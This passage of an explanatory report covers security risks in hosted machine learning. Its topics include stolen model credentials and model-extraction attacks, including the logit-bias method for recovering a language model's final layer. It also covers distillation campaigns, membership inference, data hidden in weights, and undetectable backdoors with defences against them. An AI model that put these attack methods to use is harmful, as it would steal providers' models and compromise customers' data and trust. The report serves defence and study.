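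Early in 2026, XM Cyber found that users with few permissions in Google's Vertex AI could obtain the credentials of service agents. Google creates these identities for its services, and they have far more permissions than those users. Google replied that the system was working as intended.

These findings let a junior employee, a malicious model or an intruder with limited access take over much more of a single customer's account, but none let a stranger cross from one customer's account into another's. For a hospital or bank, such a takeover may matter as much as a leak between companies, because one account can hold the data of many departments. Customers can reduce the risk by replacing default roles with narrower ones and by giving each sensitive project its own account. Amazon's and Microsoft's changes helped without customers having to act, but where a provider considers broad access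 normal, customers have to find and restrict it themselves.

### Stolen access to models

An attacker who has a customer's credentials doesn't need a flaw in the platform. Sysdig, a cloud security company, uses the name LLMjacking for the unauthorised use of hosted language models through stolen credentials or exposed access points. Thieves can use the model themselves or sell access to others. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), victims have received fraudulent cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands, and underground markets trade in model credentials. The Amazon keys left in public machine images were already worth stealing in 2011, but hosted models make such keys more valuable because people will buy access to the models.

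The theft can begin in a system unrelated to AI. Wiz's *llmjacking via laravel exploitation* describes attackers who broke into a public website through an old software flaw, found cloud credentials there and tried to use them to access Anthropic's Claude models. Attackers also use scripts to check which Amazon, Microsoft and Google model services a stolen credential can use. The scripts do this without sending a prompt, probably to avoid detection, so the bill may be the first visible sign of the theft.

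Besides running up a bill, the thief may be able to read stored conversations or use private models, depending on the credential's permissions. Providers can also leak these credentials. Two of NEAR AI's customers had API keys in logs that the intruder could read, and NEAR AI had to revoke the keys.

A stolen key does much less damage if it expires within hours, works for only one model and has a firm spending limit. Alerts also help when the key is used from a new place or for an unfamiliar model. But a spending alert arrives only after the thief has started spending, and a strict limit can interrupt the customer's own service on a busy day. Short-lived, narrow credentials have neither problem, so they are the better first step.

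### Several barriers between tenants

SemiAnalysis defines a bad design as one in which a single mistake immediately exposes another tenant. At some providers, its testers could escape from a container, but a virtual machine still separated them from other tenants. At the provider with the shared dashboard, one key was enough to expose another tenant.

Extra barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting through both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If both barriers depend on an operator who never installs updates, the chance can be close to 10%, so the second barrier adds little. Much the same happened on the shared Kubernetes cluster, where the old software, faulty network rules and exposed agents all came from poor maintenance.

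The cases point to a fairly specific set of barriers:

| Barrier | Case that supports it |
|---|---|
| Separate servers, or at least a virtual machine around each tenant's containers | Escapes through CVE-2025-23266 |
| Networks that block traffic between tenants unless someone allows it | The shared Kubernetes cluster and SAP AI Core |
| Access checks where data is stored | The monitoring key |
| A full reset between tenants, including network cards | BlueField cards and leftover disk data |
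| Narrow roles and short-lived credentials | SageMaker's default roles and stolen model access |

Large AI companies already demand much of this. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole clusters, control the software themselves and usually give the provider's staff read-only access at most. Smaller customers can seldom negotiate such terms, but they can ask vCluster's questions before signing, such as whether two tenants ever use the same server and whether the provider reinstalls a machine before giving it to the next customer. They can also test some of the answers, for example by getting the provider's permission to try to reach machines outside their own network.

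Customers of a model API cannot do either, and with separate servers they would lose the savings from batching. They depend on the serving program to keep track of every cache page. The most useful barriers for them are low-overhead checks inside that program, such as page tags and checksums, together with launch tests that check the content of the answers. Cloudflare is working towards leaving its integrity checks on everywhere, and since the measured overhead is less than 1%, other providers have little reason to wait until they have had a leak themselves. A customer with especially sensitive text can pay for a private copy of the model or split a very long prompt into shorter ones. Splitting prompts would have avoided the GLM-5.3 fault.

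## What a prediction interface gives away

A paying customer can use ordinary queries to learn things about a hosted model that its owner wants to keep secret. Every answer depends on the model's weights, so a customer with enough answers can sometimes work out the weights. With the small models that Amazon hosted in 2016, this could produce an exact copy. With large language models, it has so far produced one layer or an imitation of the model's behaviour. Answers can also show whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

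### Solving for the weights of a small model

Before chatbots, companies mostly used hosted machine learning for predictions, such as whether a borrower would repay a loan. A customer uploaded a table of past cases, and the service trained a model and answered queries about new ones. Amazon and Google did not let customers download the trained model. Google and a smaller company, BigML, let a model's owner charge other people for predictions, which only made sense if the buyers could not copy the model.

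Most services returned a confidence score with each prediction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used these scores to recover the models. Their simplest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each of a case's *d* features by a weight, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

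Rearranging this gives

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose *x* and received *p*, so each query yields one linear equation in which only the *d* weights and *b* are unknown. That makes *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 suitably different queries are enough to find them. With two features, three queries reveal the whole model:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Returned p | log(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
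| (0, 0) | 0.269 | −1.0 | b = −1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1.0 | w₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | w₂ = −0.5 |

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and 113 at most, to copy each of the two-category models they tested. At Google's minimum price of 50 cents per 1,000 queries, copying one would have cost less than ten cents, however much data its owner had used to train it.

To copy models on Amazon's service, the researchers first had to work out how it prepared the data. By default, Amazon sorted numerical inputs into bins and did not disclose the bin edges. The researchers found the edges by varying one input until the score jumped. Copying a model took between 278 and 1,485 queries and cost 3 to 15 cents, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

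BigML's models were decision trees, which put a case through a series of tests that end at one of many "leaves", each with its own prediction and score. The score often identifies the leaf, so an attacker can find where the tree splits by changing one input at a time and seeing when the score changes, without an equation to solve. Extracting a credit-rating tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, and another tree took 4,013 queries. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

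An exact or nearly exact copy of a model also makes other attacks easier. In one experiment, an attacker could have reconstructed recognisable pictures of all 40 people in a face-recognition model's training data with about 41,000 queries by copying the model first, compared with about 800,000 through the interface alone.

#### Giving less detailed answers

Rounding scores to four or five decimal places had no effect on the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked far better than an attack without scores. The formula helps explain this. A score of 0.50, rounded to two places, puts w·x + b within 0.02 of zero, whereas a score of 0.99 puts it anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3. An attacker can therefore reduce the error from rounding by choosing queries with scores near 0.5.

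If the service returns only the predicted category, the attacker has to search for inputs where the answer flips from one category to another. In a two-category model, w·x + b is zero there, but each such point takes many queries to find. Tramèr and colleagues needed these numbers of queries on average:

| Type of model | With scores | With categories only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two categories | 41 | 2,050 |
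| Logistic regression, several categories | 260 | 26,000 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 |

Even the larger query counts are a weak deterrent. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 108,200 queries would have cost about $11, although the resulting copy of the neural network was slightly less faithful. Today's language models resist these methods mainly because of their size and structure; the neural networks in these tests had at most a few thousand weights.

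### Recovering the last layer of a language model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) targets only the final layer of a language model, which is simple enough to attack with linear algebra.

The earlier layers turn a prompt into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's hidden width. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

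scores = W × hidden list

GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while a typical width *h* is a few thousand. Each long list of scores is a mixture of the same *h* columns of *W*. In a toy model with four tokens and a width of two, two prompts might produce the scores (1, 1, 3, 0) and (2, 1, 5, 1). A third might produce their sum, (3, 2, 8, 1), and any further prompt will also give some combination of the first two lists.

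The rank of a stack of such lists is the size of the largest set of them in which none can be built from the others. It rises with each new prompt until it reaches the model's width, *h*. In practice, rounding errors make every list slightly independent of the rest, so the attacker looks for the point where additional independent components drop sharply in size. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, this drop came at 2,047.

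No commercial service returned the full list of scores, but some offered two features that together revealed it. One gave the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. The other, called logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to discourage a word. The attack combined them:

1. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to four tokens, which pushes them into the top five beside the token that was already likeliest.
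2. The attacker subtracts the likeliest token's log-probability from each of the four, then subtracts *B*. This gives each token's original score relative to the likeliest one.
3. The attacker repeats this for other tokens, then for other prompts.

To find the width, the attacker needs slightly more than *h* scores from each of slightly more than *h* prompts. For a width of 1,024, that is a little over a million scores, or about 260,000 queries at four scores each. Recovering *W* itself requires scores for the whole vocabulary.

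With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

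OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct but asked the team not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak and estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width at about 4,096.

This partial copy cannot be run as a model. The attack recovers even this layer only up to a linear transformation, because a provider could multiply *W* by another matrix, undo the change in the earlier layers and get identical answers. In LLaMA 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 and a width of 4,096, the final layer holds about 131 million weights, less than 2% of the total. The earlier layers are not linear, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Still, they obtained weights from a commercial model through its ordinary interface, whereas the cache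 attack on shared processors revealed only layer sizes and required the attacker to be on the same machine.

#### How the interfaces changed

The researchers notified providers in December 2023. Their blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), says that Google changed its service after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted the use of logit bias together with log-probabilities. On 4 March, a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed that biases no longer seemed to change which tokens appeared in the returned list. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

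The restriction means the attack requires more queries, but doesn't prevent it. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can adjust the biases until the model's chosen token changes and infer the scores from that. The best method took 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. A provider could also add fake dimensions to the final layer. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. Removing logit bias is simpler, but some customers use it for legitimate work.

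### Imitating a model from its answers

A competitor usually cares more about what a model can do than about its exact weights. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation requires only the text of the answers, so restricting scores does not prevent it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but most AI companies' terms forbid customers from using the answers to build a competing model.

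In their 2024 blog post, Carlini's team wrote that stealing or distilling a model was generally no cheaper than training one. Two years later, American companies and agencies were describing industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so checking accounts one at a time would miss much of this activity. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report.

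In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The advisory describes requests sent through ordinary APIs, cloud providers, relays that hide the customer's identity, and shared premium subscriptions. If one route was blocked, software switched to another. The companies particularly wanted the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because this reasoning shows how to reach a result as well as the result itself.

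The claim that the companies collected this text seems well supported, since Anthropic and the agencies describe similar methods. It is less clear how much the text contributed to the companies' models. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the volume of text collected does not show how good a model would have been without it. Some of the advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out.

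#### Whether providers can stop it

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The measures restrict access to Claude's reasoning, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Hiding the reasoning should make an imitation worse, because the copier sees only the final answers. Anthropic calls its evidence early, and its figures can cover only the distillation it recognises.

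Defenses against distillation can also block honest customers. The classifiers that detect distillation wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of cases, but a customer may still have to pay for a blocked request, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). If the 0.1% figure applies to each request, a company that sends 100,000 a day could have up to 100 blocked by mistake.

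The US agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers. This seems worse than blocking them, because a wrongly suspected customer would receive poorer answers without knowing it. The customer would find it hard to distinguish this from the provider secretly substituting a cheaper model.

Neither measure helps much when a competitor buys conversations from someone else. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as hard to close. A relay, for example, could sell the conversations it forwards without sending the provider any suspicious requests.

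### Testing whether a record was in the training data

An attacker may want to learn about the people in the training data rather than copy the model. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with a certain disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that person's diagnosis. A dishonest trainer can hide data in a model, but ordinary training can also leak information about the training data by accident.

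Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often behave differently on records they have seen before. They may be more confident about them, for example. To learn what the difference looks like, the attacker trains "shadow" models that imitate the target:

1. The attacker obtains records similar to the target's training data. Without any, the attacker can alter random records until the target classifies them confidently.
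2. The attacker uploads some of these records to the service that trained the target, and has it train several shadow models.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with records it was trained on and an equal number it was not, and labels the answers "in" or "out".
4. A further model learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and gives the returned scores to this further model.

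The main test used models that sorted 10,000 shoppers into 100 groups by what they had bought. Half the records tested were from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attack identified a record as training data, it was right 94% of the time on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's for the typical group. These figures are precision, though the paper's introduction calls them accuracy. The attack also found nearly all the training records. On hospital records from Texas, precision was above 70% for half the categories.

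#### The role of overfitting

An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training records that do not apply to others, so it performs much better on those records than on new ones. The results for Google's service show how this gap affects the attack:

| Task | Model's accuracy on training records | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, 2 categories | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
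| Purchases, 2 categories | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 20 categories | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| Purchases, 100 categories | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Locations, 30 categories | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

When a model's training and test accuracy were almost equal, the attack did no better than guessing. But the location model had nearly as large a gap between the two as the 100-category purchase model and leaked far less, so overfitting is not the only cause of leakage. More categories mean more scores in each answer, which gives the attacker more information. The type of model also matters, since one of the Amazon models was more overfitted than Google's but leaked less.

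Withholding the scores only partly helped. On a purchase model that the researchers trained themselves, it reduced the attack's accuracy from 92% to 66%. The attack still partly worked because the model made different mistakes on records it had been trained on and on new ones. Regularisation, which discourages large weights during training, worked better. A moderate amount cut the attack's accuracy to 77% and raised the model's own accuracy on new records from 66% to 72%, so it is worth using even if the owner doesn't care about privacy. A stronger setting cut the attack's accuracy to 53%, but the model's accuracy fell to 63%.

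The balanced test also makes the attack look more precise than it would be if training records were rarer. At 94% precision, with nearly every training record found, the attack wrongly flags about 6% of the other records. If an attacker asked about 100 people and only one was in the data, the attack would typically flag that person and wrongly flag about six others, for a precision of roughly 14%.

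*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar problem with LiRA, a stronger attack. LiRA trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target resembles more. Its precision fell from nearly perfect to much lower when the target was well regularised and few of the tested records were members. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank records by risk, which an owner can do before releasing a model.

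#### Large language models

Most language models are trained on each piece of text only once or a few times, which limits overfitting. Simple membership tests, such as measuring how well the model predicts a text, often do little better than guessing whether the text was in the training data. Some studies reported better results, but they compared older training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so their tests may just have detected the difference in date.

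In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to find out whether a stronger test, LiRA, would work. They measured it by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other text, which is 0.5 for guessing. After one pass through a training set of the usual size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, depending on the model, and larger models were not consistently more exposed. LiRA therefore detects a real signal, but it is too weak to reveal much about most individual texts.

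Training on a text more than once makes it easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-weight model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Texts that the model saw late in training also tended to be easier to detect. A company that fine-tunes a hosted model with several passes over a small set of customer records may therefore face a greater risk than the maker of the original model, and should test for it before letting outsiders query the fine-tuned model.

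An outsider would find it hard to run LiRA against a large commercial model. Hayes and colleagues used 128 reference models for each attack, and almost no one can afford to train even one model as large as the target. The attack also needs the probability that the target model assigns to the text being tested. OpenAI's API used to return probabilities for the tokens in a customer's prompt, but OpenAI has removed that option.

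## Trusting a provider to train a model

Membership tests rely on traces that honest training leaves by accident. A dishonest trainer can deliberately store far more of the training data in a model, or make the model misbehave on inputs that only the trainer knows how to construct. Customers usually judge a model by its accuracy on held-out examples, which either kind of tampering can leave almost unchanged.

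### Training code that hides data in the model

Suppose a hospital trains a model with another company's code on a computer with no outside connection, so the code can read every record but can't send any out. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) pointed out in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that the finished model still leaves the computer. If the hospital publishes the model or lets others query it, whoever wrote the code may be able to recover records from it. Running the code inside protected hardware doesn't prevent this, because the records are contained in the model the hospital has accepted.

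The simplest hiding place is the last digits of the weights. Each weight in these experiments was a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction. The malicious code trains the model normally, then compresses and encrypts some of the training data and writes it over the last bits of each fraction. Replacing the last 20 bits changes a weight by less than an eighth (2²⁰/2²³), and most of the models tolerated nearly that many replacements without losing accuracy. The capacity is

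hidden bits = number of weights × bits replaced per weight

A model with ten million weights and 20 replaced bits in each could hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes, which is enough for about four million words of English even without compression. However, the customer can erase any hidden message, without knowing whether there is one, by overwriting the same bits with random values. This should reduce accuracy no more than the attack did.

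Data hidden in the signs of the weights is harder to erase, because flipping signs at random would ruin the model. Here a positive weight stands for 1 and a negative one for 0. During training, the code adds a penalty for weights whose sign does not match the secret data:

penalty = (λ / number of weights) × total size of the weights with the wrong sign

A larger λ makes more of the signs match. The penalty looks much like ordinary regularisation, so a customer who skims the code may not notice it. Ten million weights would hold 1.25 megabytes this way, though some of the bits would be wrong.

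An attacker who can only query the model can hide the data in labels instead:

1. The code generates meaningless images from a secret key.
2. It gives each image a label that encodes the next piece of the training data. With two categories, a label encodes one bit.
3. It trains the model on the real and the meaningless images together.
4. The attacker later generates the same images again, submits them to the model and reads the data from the answers.

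Training programs often add altered copies of real images to the data, so the extra images need not look suspicious. Recovering a grey portrait of 50 by 50 pixels, at four bits per pixel, takes 10,000 queries to a model that only distinguishes men from women, because each answer reveals one bit. Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable portraits from such a model by adding 170,000 images to its training data.

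| Hiding place | Task | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with hidden data | Data hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last digits | Recognising objects | 92.89% | 92.75% | 8.3 million bits |
| Last digits | Sorting newsgroup posts | 80.58% | 80.60% | 70% of the training posts |
| Signs | Recognising objects | 92.89% | 92.31% | 56 images |
| Labels | Distinguishing men and women | 97.44% | 96.94% | 17 portraits |
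| Labels | Recognising objects | 92.89% | 91.48% | 50 images |

A customer who didn't know what accuracy to expect would hardly notice most of these losses. The largest model tested had only 2.6 million weights, and modern models have far more, which gives them more room to memorise data. When the researchers shrank one of their networks, it stayed about as accurate at its real task but memorised much less, which is a reason to prefer the smallest model that performs the task well enough. If the customer uploads its data to the provider, the provider can copy the file without using any of these tricks.

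### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor makes a model behave normally until an input contains a particular trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) first demonstrated this danger for outsourced training. Its street-sign classifier did well on ordinary test images but mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a special sticker. The backdoor could survive retraining the network for another task, where the trigger reduced accuracy by 25% on average.

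Researchers then built detectors that search for a small change that pushes inputs into one category. Attackers responded by spreading triggers across the whole image. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no detector can find some backdoors unless it also breaks widely trusted cryptography.

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits. It could sell this service to applicants.

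#### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training method, which returns an ordinary model, with a dishonest one, which returns a backdoored model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the model's answer on any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test that runs in a reasonable time, the chances of flagging a backdoored model and an honestly trained one differ by a negligible amount.

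"Negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n increases, where n is the security setting, roughly the length of the key. The tester can only submit inputs and read answers in the black-box version, but also has all the weights in the white-box version.

#### A digital signature as the trigger

A digital signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can produce a valid one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues turn this into a backdoor for any classifier:

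1. The trainer adds a small network that runs beside the original one and contains the public key.
2. The small network treats part of each input as a message, which includes the answer the attacker wants, and another part as its signature.
3. If the signature is valid, the combined model gives the answer in the message. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.
4. To activate the backdoor, the trainer signs the applicant's details and writes the signature into digits that hardly matter.

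The backdoored and original models differ only on inputs with a valid signature, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a difference. Testing therefore cannot rule the backdoor out. Random tests would almost certainly miss even a much cruder trigger. If the trigger consisted of 100 secret yes-or-no conditions, a random input would meet them all with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a billion tests would find it with a probability of less than one in 10²¹. Somebody with the weights could read those conditions and use the trigger, but reading the public key of the signature-based backdoor would not help them sign an input.

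A person with the weights can still see that the model contains a signature checker, which *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes as easy to discover by inspection.

#### Hiding from someone who has the weights

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues used a simpler network, with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, g a list of random weights and b a random shift. Training adjusts only how the units' outputs are combined.

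The dishonest trainer chooses a secret list s and draws each g so that g·s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by an odd number of half turns:

cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every unit's output changes sign, which flips the decision. The rigged weights look like ordinary random ones, and telling them apart is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers depend on the same kind of problem being hard.

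| Backdoor | What the tester may examine | What must be hard | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Answers only | Reversing some easily computed function | Any classifier |
| Rigged cosine units | Weights and training data | Lattice problems, even for a quantum computer | One hidden layer of random cosine units |
| Rigged ReLU units | Weights and training data | Finding a faint sparse pattern in random data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units |

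ReLU units, which are common in neural networks, replace negative values with zero. In both white-box constructions, the trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

Further training by the customer may not help. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that a trainer can put three copies of a network side by side and take a majority vote. A small change to any single weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, leaves the weights unchanged. Three identical copies would look odd to anyone inspecting the weights, but a customer who only runs a standard fine-tuning program wouldn't see them.

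#### How far this applies to real models

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the secret key in the cosine construction adds little power, because somebody without it can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and gives its owner a provable advantage. Adding a secret list of numbers to any input leaves the output almost unchanged, which could make a forbidden item look like a permitted one. Even unlimited computing power would hardly help a tester detect the backdoor. But it only works if the network's first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress the input and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.

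In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) used models closer to those in common use. They hid a faint pattern under random noise in the last layers of already trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time, and three existing detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12. The backdoor reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a careful customer might notice. Their proof also compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, so it doesn't cover a customer who has the original and checks whether the weights match.

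The theory is weaker for language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes a backdoor for them that nobody can trigger without the key, even if they have the weights, but an inspector may still be able to detect it. Another construction hides the trigger completely using program obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. These results make a clean test report weak evidence that the trainer was honest, though they don't show that any provider has planted such a backdoor.

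### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without first checking for germs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, apply the same idea to models, starting from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Imagine a program that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it starts again from zero on reaching n, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y safely, the user picks a random number u and asks the program for three results:

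x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of failing, so the final answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, though the user never finds out which inputs were faulty.

The same approach works for a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the input. The user picks two random inputs on a line through the original input, runs the model on both, and fits a straight line to the two results to estimate the answer for the original. Repeating this and taking the median removes the influence of occasional bad answers. An attacker would have to corrupt the model's answers on a large share of inputs to control the result, and the model would then fail an ordinary accuracy test.

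The number of queries does not depend on how many features an input has, but errors can grow considerably. To guarantee an answer within δ, the basic method needs a model that is within δ/(20n) on almost all inputs, where n is the number of features. With 50 features, if a model is nearly always within $1 of the true price, its corrected answers are guaranteed only to be within $1,000. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reduce this growth somewhat when the noise in the data is harmless. They also cover polynomials, where errors grow much faster, and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

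A common defence against manipulated inputs is to add random noise to an input and average the model's answers. This is less reliable against a malicious trainer, because it assumes that the model is right about most nearby inputs, and the trainer can make the model wrong about all the inputs near a target. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that averaging works if the customer knows how large the trigger's changes to an input can be, but a dishonest trainer has no reason to reveal this.

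Removal is attractive because it does not assume that the trainer is honest. It does require an assumption about the task, and its guarantees do not yet apply to language models because nobody has a simple formula for which answers a chatbot should give.

### Making the trainer prove its work

The customer could instead check the training itself. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) proposes a method in which the trainer saves the weights at regular checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones.

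The results rarely match exactly, because computers round numbers and GPUs add them in varying orders. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The verifier therefore accepts any result within a set distance of the recorded one.

A dishonest trainer can exploit that tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) attacked the scheme within months, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) showed how to forge a record for a stolen model with a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed, whatever settings the verifier used. It concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works. A forged record can also list different training data for the same final weights. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) explains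 that a trainer could then appear both to have used and not to have used a disputed document.

#### Repeating the training exactly

Newer systems remove the tolerance. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step and get identical bits on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor. They fixed the order of every addition, the sequence of the data and the way the software draws random numbers. Matrix multiplication runs several times slower as a result. One person cannot repeat the whole run, so the team published the data and regular checkpoints and invited many people to check a few steps each.

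A company can't publish confidential data, but it can give an auditor access. In *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), the provider hands over a hash of each training step's record, so that it cannot change the record later. The auditor chooses steps at random only after receiving the hashes, then repeats those steps from the nearest checkpoint. In one test on a model with 7 billion weights, the auditor rejected a record that gave the size of an update as zero when it was about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took 145.

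If k of N steps are bad and the auditor picks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 200 steps and ten checks, the chance is 41% for ten bad steps but only 5% for one. To catch a single bad step with 90% probability, the auditor would have to pick 180 of the 200. Starting from an earlier checkpoint covers some extra steps, which helps a little. This matters because, as Donaghy and colleagues note, a few poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

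Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds of catching faults by concentrating on steps with unusual changes. Compared with random checking, this cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two sets of steps with the wrong learning rate (the size of the adjustments). For skipped updates it took 38% longer, because those steps did not look unusual. They also chose the number of checks using their knowledge of the planted faults, which a real auditor would not have.

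#### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that somebody performed a computation correctly without revealing the secret data. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, produced such proofs for fine-tuning models of up to 13 billion weights with LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, also tie the proof to a declared training program and a fixed dataset. Such proofs take a lot of computation. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite an overhead of up to 15 minutes for proving that a model with 13 billion weights produced a single token correctly. They say the same overhead restricts zkLoRA to LoRA fine-tuning.

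In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training of a language model takes too much computation to be practical. They instead prove only how well the finished model scores on texts that an auditor chooses. This takes much less computation, but a backdoored model can get the same score as an honestly trained one.

| System | Largest model reported | Main cost | What it can establish |
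|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.61 billion weights | Much slower matrix multiplication | That any step someone repeats is correct |
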